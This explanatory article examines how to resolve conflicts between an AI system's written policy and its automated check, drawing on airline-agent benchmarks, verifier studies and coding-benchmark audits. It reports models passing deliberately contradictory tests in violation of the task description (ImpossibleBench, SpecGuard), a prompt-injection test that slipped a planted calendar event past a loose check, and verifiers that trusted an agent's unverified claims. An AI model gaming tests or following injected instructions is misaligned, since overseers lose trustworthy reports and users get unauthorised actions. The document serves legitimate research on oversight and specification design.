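# Human adjudication when an AI rule's text and its automated check disagree

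## How an AI rule comes to exist as both text and check

Human adjudication of rule conflicts means having a person decide a case when a written rule for an AI system and the automated version of that rule give different answers. These conflicts can occur because many such rules exist in both forms. For example, an airline that lets a language model change bookings will have a policy in ordinary English, and it may also have a program between the model and the booking database that allows or blocks each change. The program is supposed to implement the policy, but sometimes its results differ from what the policy requires.

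A specification is the full set of rules for how an AI system should behave, and a prose rule is one of those rules written in ordinary language. A check is the version of a rule that a machine applies. It can be code, a test, a logical formula, or a language model that judges actions against written criteria. Most of the examples below come from the airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers and changes their records through software tools. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, counted 43 requirements in the policy's 167 lines. Some are plain numbers, such as a limit of five passengers per reservation. Others concern the conversation, such as the duty to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The airline policy is probably one of the easier cases, because a specification for a general-purpose assistant also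 has to cover honesty, harm and other matters that are harder to reduce to a condition.

### Why the text alone is not enough

The simplest way to apply a policy is to put it in the model's prompt and trust the model to follow it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this on the airline tasks with a 26-billion-parameter open model. The model made 353 calls that changed a record, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke a clause of the policy. Larger models do better but are still unreliable. Kang and colleagues ran each airline task four times, and GPT 5.4 got all four right on about 46% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 72%. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 solved 74.6% of the benchmark's telecom tasks in all three of its runs. These success rates reflect every kind of failure, including giving up too early, so they are only a rough guide to how often a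 model breaks a rule.

Developers build automated checks because each action has to be compared with the policy before it takes effect, for every customer. A person could do this, but a company that needed a person for each call would have little reason to run the agent.

### How a prose rule becomes a check

In the oldest method, a programmer reads the clause and codes its condition by hand, so "at most five passengers" becomes a comparison of two numbers. Yu and colleagues wrote 16 rules this way for the airline policy and nine for a retail policy, to count violations. When they audited the rules, they found that the rules had missed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, so they added two more retail rules to close that gap and a similar one.

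Their own system, NOMOS, does the translation automatically and produces a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. It works in four passes:

1. A program cuts the policy into clauses.
2. A language model maps each clause to candidate rules. It may only use conditions from a fixed list that people prepared beforehand, and because its output varies, the compiler runs it five times and later takes a majority vote.
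3. A program with no model in it repairs or rejects candidates that could not function.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a ban on the tool `update_reservation_flights` whenever the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. Once the rules exist, the gate makes each decision in microseconds without a language model.

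The third pass checks only the form of the candidate rules, but it can catch serious defects. From a retail clause about authenticating the customer first, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. In the airline compilation, 29 of 79 candidates had a structural defect, and 10 rules remained after the compiler had also merged duplicates. The pass does not compare the meaning of a rule with the meaning of its sentence in the policy. Parts of the policy also have no check at all, since the model drew candidates from only six of the eight airline sections.

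Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, compile policies into propositional logic. "Do not publish sensitive info" becomes

¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content),

which means that the two conditions must never be true together. The formula is exact. But a language model reads each event and decides whether `sensitive_info` is true of it, so a faithful formula can still return a wrong verdict.

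In a test, the agent runs through a scenario and a program inspects the result. τ²-bench scores agents this way, mainly by the final state of the database, and such a test can miss a violation that leaves the right records behind. Yu and colleagues found that 52 of 239 retail runs with a passing score breached at least one written clause. In most of these breaches, the agent relied on a single "yes" to make a second change.

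*Think Before You Act* describes a mixed design called JevAct. Under the airline policy it enforces, a customer may cancel if any one of four conditions holds: the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. Claude Opus 4.6 first turned the policy into 86 yes/no questions about six tools, then wrote a Boolean rule for each tool to combine the answers. The cancellation rule requires, among other things, that one of the four conditions holds, that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, and that the customer requested and confirmed the cancellation. Last, Claude wrote Python functions for anything that needs arithmetic, such as the hours since booking. During a conversation, a smaller model called Kev assigns a probability to each answer, and the gate records a "no" if the probability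 of "yes" is 0.05 or less and a "yes" otherwise.

Sensible engineering decisions make this check differ from its text in places. The developers reasoned that real violations are rare, so they dropped any question on which Kev reported confident violations in more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. That removed 17 of the 86 airline questions, and the gate treats a dropped question as answered "yes". Small differences in wording can also separate the check from the text. In the telecom policy, the step "enable roaming" was compiled into a question that also accepted "the user is not traveling", so the step looked settled when nobody had asked about travel. The developers had to add an instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody has discussed it.

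### Graders and rubrics

A model grader is a language model that judges whether a response or action complies with a rule. Its rubric is a short statement of what counts as compliance in one scenario. Kang and colleagues built a very similar system. They used GPT 5.4 to generate a checklist for each tool that changes records, then used a further model pass to compare the checklists with the policy and edit them. Before a change takes effect, a verifier model reads the conversation, marks each item as met or not met, and passes or blocks the tool call.

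A rubric is prose that a grader interprets much as a person interprets the policy, so one could call it a second draft of the specification rather than a check. It counts as a check here because a machine applies it with no person involved, and because its content can differ from the rule it restates. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text from their verifier and left only the checklist, it blocked 60.1% of attempted changes, up from 44.1%. They also switched to a harsher rule under which any unmet item forces a block, so an unknown part of the increase comes from that switch. A rubric also adds another possible source of error, since the grader may misapply correct wording.

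Graders exist in the first place because simpler checks lack information. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on an earlier record lookup. A booking call made after the customer said "yes" can be identical, character for character, to one made without asking, and a guard that sees only the call must treat both alike. They state the loss exactly. Let A be the pending call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies given both. If squared error measures the guard's mistakes, the best guard that sees only A does worse than the best guard that sees everything by

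E[Var(p(H, A) | A)],

the average variance of compliance across histories that end in the same call. The term is zero only if the history never makes a difference. More computation cannot reduce it. A check of this type will therefore disagree with its text on some cases however carefully a programmer writes it.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict is a case, meaning one action in its circumstances, on which a reasonable reading of the prose rule and the rule's check give different verdicts. A faulty check may agree with its text for months before a customer's situation produces different verdicts. Disagreements that arise only from a perverse reading of the text do not count as conflicts.

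There are four kinds, according to where the gap comes from:

- The check mistranscribes clear text. A telecom clause requires the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and an early NOMOS compilation forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue.
- The check is stricter or looser than the text. The compiled basic-economy rule blocks a cabin upgrade on unchanged flights, which another clause of the airline policy permits.
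- The text is vague and the check picked one reading. The airline policy requires a "yes" before a change, and a check has to fix whether one "yes" covers several announced changes.
- The text is silent or contradicts itself. An agent creates thousands of empty files, no rule covers exhausting a machine's resources, and the check allows it.

The violation rate can depend heavily on how the rule is read. In the same transcripts, 66.3% of the small model's airline changes were violations if every change required a separate "yes", compared with 36.8% if one "yes" was enough for each announced batch.

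A check that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because nobody complains about an action that went through. In one test, Yu and colleagues planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled check tested only whether the user had requested any change. The user had requested an email, so the check allowed the planted event into the calendar.

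Silence fits the definition only loosely, since the text gives no verdict for the check to differ from. It belongs on the list because a check always returns a result, and an "allow" returned because no rule applies is a decision nobody made. Contradiction fits more easily. If one clause promised a refund for every cancelled flight and another ruled out refunds on the cheapest tickets, any check would conflict with one of them when a flight on one of those tickets was cancelled.

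### Two running cases

Case A is a real transcription error. The airline policy lets a gold member flying business class check four bags free of charge, but the checklist that GPT 5.4 generated from that policy allows only three. Extra bags cost $50 each, so a member with four bags would owe nothing under the policy and $50 under the checklist. A model compared the checklist with the policy and did not correct the error. Kang and colleagues found it when they audited all 48 checklist items by hand, though most of the policy's requirements had been transcribed correctly. They point out that language models both generated and reviewed the checklist, so agreement between the two steps was not independent validation. The audit does not establish that the wrong number ever changed an outcome, because the verifier also had the policy, with an instruction to treat it as authoritative, and may have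 used the correct number.

Yang and colleagues wrote Case B as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often such cases occur. The rule is "Do not delete critical system files", and the policy does not define "critical". An agent tries to delete `/tmp/agent_cache.log`, a temporary log file. The component that tracks facts sets `target_is_critical` to true because it loosely associates log files with system importance, and the formula registers a violation. A language model acting as referee overrides the formula and allows the deletion. A human expert later reads the incident record and rewrites the condition to depend on the file's location.

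Case B is better described as a problem of vagueness than as a plain false alarm, even though hardly anyone would think a temporary log critical. The check's condition, "Is the file critical to system operation?", repeats the policy's undefined word "critical", so the software had to interpret it. Somebody therefore has to decide what the rule should mean, whereas in case A anyone who compares the two documents can see that the checklist is wrong.

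### From conflict to amendment

When a person decides conflicts by default, the steps run in this order:

1. A person or a program notices that the prose rule and its check give different verdicts on a case.
2. The system applies an interim outcome, which is whatever it does with the disputed case until a decision arrives. It may block the action, allow it or hold it.
3. The system passes the conflict to a person instead of settling it automatically. This is escalation, and the person is the reviewer.
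4. The reviewer works out whether the text, the check or both are at fault.
5. The reviewer issues a ruling, a decision on the conflict with its reasons. Once on record, the ruling can serve as precedent for later, similar cases.
6. The people who maintain the specification and its checks make an amendment, a change to the prose rule, the check or both.

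## Why a person decides by default

A prose rule and its automated check are two records of what somebody wanted an AI system to do. For example, an airline's managers decide how many free bags a gold member gets, a policy writer puts the number into a document, and a programmer or a model copies it into a check. A mistake can enter at either of the last two steps. When the two records differ, at least one is wrong, but rereading them doesn't show which, because the wrong number can be just as plausible as the right one.

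Even in Case A, where the policy allows four free bags and the checklist allows three, comparing the documents isn't enough to show which is wrong. Blaming the checklist depends on knowing that GPT 5.4 derived it from the policy. If the airline had cut the allowance to three last month, and engineers had updated the checklist but nobody had edited the policy, the documents would contain the same numbers but the policy would be out of date.

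The basic argument for escalating conflicts between a rule's text and its check to a person by default is that a reviewer can look for evidence outside both, such as the rule's purpose, its history, or what the people who wrote it remember. A standing instruction to favour the text or the check cannot take that evidence into account. In some conflicts, however, a standing instruction is still the better choice.

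### Fixed precedence rules

An organisation could decide in advance that whenever the text and the check conflict, it will follow the text, the check, or whichever verdict is stricter. Any of these policies would settle each case immediately and with almost no work.

Lawyers have thought the most about giving priority to the text. Rules as Code is a movement, begun in New Zealand in 2018, to publish legislation in a form that computers can process as well as in ordinary language. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) of Jersey's legislative drafting office reports that most people in the movement still regard the human-language version as the enacted law and the code as explanatory material, while a minority want the code to be the official source. CRLP points out that in Commonwealth countries the courts interpret legislation, so a government department's code records only the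 department's view, which a court may reject. A regulator may then add its guidance to that code, and a bank may add its business rules. Each added layer rests on further assumptions and is easier to challenge in court than the one before.

The same priority makes sense for many AI rules, because people can read and criticise the text, and the check usually derives from it. But in law, the priority of the text only determines which document a judge has to interpret. An AI system that follows the text automatically needs a program to interpret it, and that program is a new check. Kang and colleagues gave their verifier the whole airline policy and marked it as authoritative. When one customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", the verifier, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked the change because the reply was not the literal word "yes".

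The text may also contain no answer. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) describes a Canadian team that spent eight weeks turning the federal rules on vacation pay into code. A legislative drafter pointed out that the rules, which had appeared simple, do not cover how medical leave affects an employee's vacation pay. A payroll program has to return a figure for an employee who takes medical leave, and giving the text priority does not supply one.

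People who would give the code priority over the text want consistency. *The Fight Over Rules As Code* presents the case for drafting text and code together, partly because the code then provides "a single, authoritative interpretation" of the rules. Everyone gets the same answer and can run the code beforehand to find out what it will be. The OECD also expects an official coded version to reduce misreadings, though it adds that legislation should not become subservient to operational requirements.

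Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, argues that legal rules must be interpreted in the circumstances where they apply, but self-executing code takes effect before anyone has interpreted the rule. People may then treat a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate when it is not. *Encoding legislation*, a study of how to translate statutes into code accurately, illustrates the possible losses with mistaken welfare debts that ran into the thousands and a class action that settled for over $1.8 billion.

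Following the stricter verdict is attractive for safety because an action goes ahead only if both the rule's text and its check permit it, but the system then refuses more legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues' checklist-only verifier, which blocked a change whenever any item was unmet, comes close to this policy. With it, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 28.8% of its runs on tasks that required a booking change, compared with 44.2% when the verifier also had the policy text and could treat the checklist as advice. Both verifiers caught every violation, so the extra strictness prevented no additional violations in that test, although the missing policy text may explain part of the difference in success rates.

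It can also be unclear which verdict is stricter. In case A, the three-bag limit is stricter on the customer, but charging a gold member $50 for the fourth bag breaches the policy. If a rule requires the agent to pay a refund, blocking the payment violates the rule.

### Evidence that either side can be wrong

A fixed rule would do little harm if one side were nearly always right. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each task has an answer key listing the actions a correct agent would take, and a program grades the agent against it. The key thus acts as a check on whether the agent followed the airline's policy.

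The audit began with suspicious patterns, such as tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then judged whether failed runs should have passed, and the researchers went through the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the written policy | 9 | The key expects the agent to cancel a basic economy booking that meets none of the conditions for cancelling |
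| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions refer to a "wasted" certificate without defining it |
| The database or the grading program has an error | 8 | A data-type error marks correct cancellations as wrong |

Five of the nine contradictions involve cancellations that the policy forbids. Three involve compensation certificates issued without the change or cancellation that the policy requires first, and one involves a forbidden change of destination. Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by the share of tasks solved in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks.

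Only the nine contradictions are conflicts between a written rule and its automated check. The ambiguous instructions concern what the simulated customer wants, not what the policy allows. The audit judged correctness by the written policy, so it could find errors in the answer key but not in the policy itself.

Kang and colleagues' audit of the airline checklist has the same limitation, and it found fewer faults. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklist covered 34 exactly and eight partially. It omitted one, the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy in some respect, and two of them had no basis in the policy. One of those two required the agent to announce the timing of a refund before acting, although the policy mentions the timing only as a fact. The checklist was too strict in several places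 and too loose in another, so a blanket decision to trust or distrust it would be wrong in some cases.

Coding benchmarks offer evidence about faults in the text as well. They are only an analogy, because their texts describe what a piece of software should do, whereas a specification describes how an AI system should behave. But they also pair a prose requirement with an automated verdict. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a problem report from a real software project and writes a code change, which passes if it satisfies a set of tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

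- In 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details that the description did not require. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A faulty test is one reason a model would fail, so the figure is not a base rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, that rate would be about 16%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since nobody in this audit examined those problems.

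OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of those as broken, while engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 as broken. The 30% estimate is closer to a base rate because the filter covered every task, though neither group studied the tasks it hadn't flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* mentions a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, perhaps partly because "unsolvable" excludes tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

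SWE-bench Pro has faults in both its tests and its prompts. Some tests are too strict or too lenient, and some prompts omit requirements or point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.

OpenAI also changed its mind about where one type of fault belongs. A SWE-bench Verified problem from the mathematics library SymPy has tests taken from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one of them. In the first audit, OpenAI called such tests "wide", which places the fault in the check. In the second, it renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the text, although the mismatch is the same. Whether the tests demand too much or the description says too little depends on what the task was supposed to measure, and a person has to find that out or decide it.

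### What each policy costs

Suppose that exactly one side is wrong in a given conflict. Let p be the chance that it is the check, L_c the loss from following a wrong check, and L_p the loss from following wrong prose. Let c be the cost of a review and e the chance that the reviewer picks the wrong side. The expected costs are:

- following the check: p·L_c
- following the prose: (1 − p)·L_p
- escalating: c + e·(p·L_c + (1 − p)·L_p)

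Escalation always costs the price of the review. A mistaken reviewer then follows whichever side is wrong, so the expected loss from a mistake is the average of the two losses, weighted by how likely each side is to be the wrong one. Some illustrative numbers, all with a review cost of 5, show when escalation pays:

| Chance that the check is wrong | Loss from following the wrong side | Reviewer's error rate | Follow the check | Follow the prose | Escalate |
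|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.1 | 60 | 40 | **15** |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 6 | **4** | 6 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.4 | 60 | **40** | 45 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.1 | 95 | **5** | 15 |

Escalation is clearly best in the first row. In the second row the stakes are too low to justify a review, and in the third the reviewer is too unreliable. In the last row the check is almost certainly the faulty side, so a person adds little. When both losses equal L, escalation beats both fixed rules if

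c < L·(min(p, 1 − p) − e).

The reviewer must therefore err less often than the better of the two fixed rules, and the stakes must be high enough to justify the review. With the first row's probabilities, the loss must exceed about 17.

A single conflict can look too small to review even when the fault behind it is large enough to justify review. In case A the airline would overcharge one customer by $50, but the same wrong number applies to every gold member who flies business class with four bags. If one ruling settles n similar conflicts, the cost of review per conflict falls to c/n. With losses of 10 and five such conflicts, escalation costs 2 per conflict and is better than following the prose. A mistaken ruling would also apply to all five, so the part of the cost per conflict that comes from reviewer error does not shrink.

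Unequal losses can favour following the stricter verdict over escalating. Suppose the check is stricter than the text, a needless block loses 10, a wrongful permission loses 1,000, and the text and the check are equally likely to be wrong. The expected loss is 5 from following the check and about 56 from escalating, nearly all of it from the reviewer's occasional wrongful permissions. The formula probably overstates the loss from escalating, because a reviewer who knew the stakes would permit the action only when very sure. Even so, these numbers are a good reason to block the action while the reviewer considers it.

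p is hard to estimate, since audits that take the policy as their standard cannot measure how often the policy is wrong. For e, there is a rough estimate from a team at Amazon AGI, which separately audited the same 50 τ-bench tasks and disagreed with Kirgis and colleagues on nine. If Kirgis and colleagues were right each time, the second team's error rate was 18%, and escalation in the first row would cost 23, still well below 40. Both teams were looking for faulty tasks, not ruling on conflicts, so the rate may not apply to such rulings.

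Careful reviewers can also miss a lot, and tired ones presumably miss more. When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones. The later audit still found about 80 faulty problems among the 500 they kept.

### Whether a strong model could decide instead

A language model could take the reviewer's place. It costs far less per case than a person, so on the formula above it needs only similar accuracy to win. Kirgis and colleagues' audit allows a direct comparison, with their own manual verdicts as the reference:

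| Auditor | Sound tasks wrongly flagged | Faulty tasks missed | Agreement on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AGI team | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 2 | 36 |

By this measure Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate as the second human team. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. OpenAI reports that benchmark faults have become easier to find because models can now inspect tests, code changes and failed attempts in depth. In 74% of cases in its SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agent pipeline had flagged.

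A separate model can be useful even when it is no more capable than the agent it reviews. Kang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 solved 46% of the airline tasks in all four runs with no review, 50% when it reconsidered its own pending changes, and 58% with a separate GPT 5.4 verifier. The self-review used the same policy and checklist as the verifier.

The τ-bench comparison, however, probably makes the models look better than they are. Kirgis and colleagues started from the models' verdicts and then checked the tasks by hand, so their reference is not fully independent of the models. Both models also erred mostly by calling sound tasks faulty, and a model with that tendency would overrule checks that were working correctly. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, by contrast, the engineers were more inclined than the agents to call a task broken. The largest gap was over tests that were too lenient,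 which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. A model reviewer might therefore be weakest on overly lenient checks, which already attract few complaints.

Some of the models' mistakes are surprisingly basic. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a Sonnet 4.6 verifier let an agent charge $192 to a customer's gift card based on the agent's statement that the card held $200. The booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. A Gemini 2.5 Pro verifier approved a booking on a flight that did not exist on the requested date. Both verifiers relied on the agent's statement without evidence from the records. Kang and colleagues suggest letting the verifier look up such facts itself, which would probably fix these errors.

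A model may already be the better choice on accuracy and price alone. Sonnet 4.5's ten disagreements in 50 tasks imply an error rate of 20%. If its reviews cost almost nothing, a ruling would cost about 20 in the first row of the cost table, against 23 for a person with an 18% error rate. With losses of 10, a ruling would cost about 2 for the model and 7 for the person. The error rates are too uncertain to settle the close comparison at high stakes, but the model's advantage at low stakes is large.

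One remaining reason to have a person decide is independence. A model that resembles the one that wrote the check may repeat the original misreading, as may have happened in case A. A model's misreading may also recur in every similar case, whereas several human reviewers will not all make the same mistake.

A more important reason is authority. In many conflicts there is no earlier intention to discover. Somebody has to choose how medical leave should affect vacation pay, or what counts as a "critical" file in case B, and that choice should belong to the organisation responsible for the rule. A model can propose an answer, but if that answer takes effect automatically, the model has written part of the specification that is supposed to govern AI systems, without agreement from anyone responsible for the rule. This objection is much weaker for plain copying errors, where the intention is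 already known.

Models can still play a large role when a person decides by default. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, models screened the tasks and investigated the suspicious ones before people judged them. An organisation could go further and let a model settle conflicts by itself where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed, provided that a person had first decided which conflicts qualify.

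## How a disagreement becomes a case for review

A reviewer can rule only on conflicts that somebody has noticed. Developers can look for conflicts by comparing the check with the rule's text before using the check, or by comparing the check's verdicts on particular cases with those reached by applying the text. They can also have people examine a sample of past verdicts, and let the AI system report conflicts it runs into.

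### Comparing the check with its text

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that blocks or allows an agent's actions according to rules in Datalog, a logical query language. People can write the rules directly, or a language model can translate them from a written policy. The researchers tested the translation on the airline policy.

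The model first splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every Datalog rule must cite the requirement it came from, so a program can list requirements with no rule and rules with no requirement. In Kang and colleagues' airline checklist, this step would probably have exposed the missing ban on changing cabin partway through a trip and the items with no basis in the policy. It would not have exposed the wrong number of bags in case A, because that item has a matching clause.

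The researchers use back-translation to compare meanings. A language model receives a Datalog rule and its number and describes in English what the rule does. The pipeline then compares this description with the original requirement. The researchers withhold the policy's wording from the model because it might otherwise interpret an ambiguous rule to match the policy and miss the fault. In case A, a back-translation of the checklist item would specify three bags, while the policy specifies four.

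Palumbo and colleagues don't separately count the errors that back-translation caught. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, measured a similar check on rules about who may use which records in health, university and conference software. Their system turned 714 policy sentences into 1,148 formal rules. A program wrote each rule back into English from a fixed template, and a language model judged whether the source sentence stated that rule. This check and five simple automatic tests sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person. Those 75 included 26 of the 31 sentences that the researchers had marked as wrongly translated. Of the rest, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct.

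Back-translation is worst at detecting what a check leaves out. The most common error in Habib and colleagues' system was to record a permission or duty only as a link between two objects, which left no rule to translate back. The simple automatic tests caught most of these. In three of the five errors that escaped, the rule had lost a condition, so it applied in all circumstances instead of only certain ones. The rest of each rule closely matched its sentence, and the judge accepted it.

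### Comparing verdicts on cases

Palumbo and colleagues' last test compares verdicts instead of wording. They ran the airline agent on ten tasks without enforcing any rules and recorded each point where FORGE would have had to make a decision. A language model judged each decision from the policy and the conversation so far. The pipeline then revised the Datalog rules until they gave the same verdicts as the judge, except where the pipeline had classified the judge's verdict as a mistake. The researchers repeated this process five times and tested each resulting set of rules on three new tasks, running each task five times.

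All five sets matched the judge's decision in every recorded case. On the new tasks, the agent succeeded in an average of 89% of its runs, ranging from 67% to 100% depending on the set. With handwritten rules, it succeeded in every run. Five more sets from an earlier version of the pipeline averaged 85%, and the worst of all ten sets reached 53%.

Seven of the eight failures in the main test were wrongly blocked cancellations in a single task. They occurred mainly because the translated rules required a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, while the policy requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded decisions could not reveal this error because they included only three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge considered violations. A rule against every cancellation would have matched those judgments equally well. Palumbo and colleagues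 therefore say that agreement with the judge measures consistency with a model's interpretation of the policy and does not establish correctness. They also used the same model as translator and judge, so if it misread the policy the same way in both roles, no disagreement would have appeared. A set of test cases should at least include permitted and forbidden examples of every action.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for conflicts in coding tasks before any agent attempts them. A model turns the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and a separate agent translates the tests. A proof checker then verifies whether the two translations contradict each other. The researchers altered the tests of SWE-bench tasks to contradict the descriptions, and compared SpecGuard with a judge that simply gave its opinion, both running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

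| Result | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found | 57.0% | about 60% |
| Conflicts wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Conflicts left inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms, but it never returned "inconclusive", although it could have. SpecGuard's inconclusive results are valuable for escalation because they show which tasks a person should look at. They leave that person a lot to review, however. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard found nine, cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. Its proofs also depend on the translations, and 52 of 60 were rated faithful in a manual audit.

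A third verdict can also show which cases a rule's text doesn't cover. FORGE's rules can derive "deny", "allow" or neither, and when they derive neither, a default applies. A developer could escalate those cases instead. This is practical only if the policy lists what is permitted, because if it lists only prohibitions, the rules would derive neither for almost every ordinary action.

People can also examine verdicts directly. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that three engineers rated 58 verdicts from an automated grader of coding tasks. They considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a solution for lacking details that were not in the task description.

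Random samples are especially useful for finding lenient checks, because they include actions that went through without complaint. They are inefficient for rare faults, though. If a fault affects a share q of cases, a sample of m cases contains at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

A fault that affects 1% of cases has a 44% chance of appearing in a sample of 58. For a 95% chance, people would have to examine about 300 cases, and they would still have to recognise the fault.

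### Reports from the AI system

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what happens when a model can report a conflict between a task's description and its tests. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no solution could satisfy both, and told the models that the description had priority. Any solution that passed the tests therefore violated the description.

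In one version, a model could end the run by flagging the task for a human. On altered SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced the share of violating passes from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the original tasks fell only slightly, which suggests that models rarely used the flag to avoid legitimate work.

The instructions already told models to stop and explain any faulty test, so the flag reduced violations well beyond what instructions alone had achieved. With looser instructions and no flag, GPT-5's violation rate was 66%. Part of the benefit may come from ending the run, because models committed more violations when they could keep resubmitting after a failure. A run that fails without raising a flag also lowers the violation rate, so the fall in violations can't be read as the number of correct reports.

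Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the flag experiment with 2026 models. The underlying behaviour was still common in at least one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, for which Biyani and Dvijotham reported a rate of 81% on altered SWE-bench tasks. Their setup may differ from the flag experiment's, and the 81% doesn't measure how the model would respond to a flag option.

Most real conflicts are probably harder to notice than those in the altered tasks. Some of those tasks contain two tests that openly contradict each other, whereas in case A the agent would have to compare the policy with a checklist it might never see. An agent that sees only the policy and the calls a check blocks can report a check that is too strict, but it gets no signal when a check is too loose.

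### Errors that the text and the check share

Comparing a text with its check can't reveal a mistake that both contain. Suppose that the text gives the wrong verdict on a share a of cases and the check on a share b, compared with what the organisation wanted, and that both are wrong on a share w. If the only verdicts are "allow" and "block", two wrong verdicts are always the same verdict, so

disagreement rate = a + b − 2w.

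If the text and the check each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of cases and are both wrong on 0.25%. If they make errors on exactly the same cases, they never disagree and are both wrong on 5%. A low disagreement rate can therefore mean that both are accurate or that both make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes are more likely when one model wrote both versions. Zietsman (2026) reviews evidence for this from programming, where one model often writes code and another reviews it. Zietsman reports that Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen found that models voting on candidate programs tend to converge on the same plausible but wrong answers. Zietsman also cites a 2025 paper on test generation, in which errors in model-written tests clustered tightly while human errors varied widely.

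Zietsman also ran three small experiments. In the third, four models reviewed five functions, each of which broke a specialist convention that the prompt did not mention. All four models missed the violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every run. Another function swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped times were the official rule, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. Zietsman planted the bugs to test the hypothesis and calls the results only directional. The models also had no written rule to consult, so the experiments are most relevant where the rule's text doesn't cover the case or a model drafted it.

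Using a judge from a different model family may help only a little. When Habib and colleagues repeated their back-translation check with such a judge, it missed four of the five errors that the first judge had missed. Those errors stayed close to the source's wording, so they may be hard for any model to spot.

To find errors that the text and the check share, an organisation needs a third record of what it wanted. For example, people who know the business could write down some cases and their correct outcomes before seeing the finished text or the check. Zietsman recommends cases like these, written so that a program can run them. They caught every planted bug in the experiments, but they had an unfair advantage because each one targeted a known bug.

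### The case file

If a flag doesn't show where the problem is, the reviewer has to find it, which can be hard. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested experts on written specifications for research projects, some of which had a gap that would obstruct implementation. On real specifications, the experts scored 91.0 at judging whether one was ready and 52.0 at locating the defect. The two scores use different measures, and a research plan is not a rule for an AI system, but the result is a good reason to point reviewers to the exact clause.

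A case file needs six entries. The one below is for case A, with an invented booking.

| Entry | Case A |
|---|---|
| Clause | A gold member in business class may check four bags free of charge |
| Check | A checklist item that allows three free bags |
| Input | A gold member books one business-class seat with four bags, and the agent proposes to charge for none of them |
| Verdicts | Policy: allowed. Checklist, read literally: not allowed, because the fourth bag costs $50 |
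| Smallest change that makes them agree | "Three" becomes "four" in the checklist, or "four" becomes "three" in the policy |
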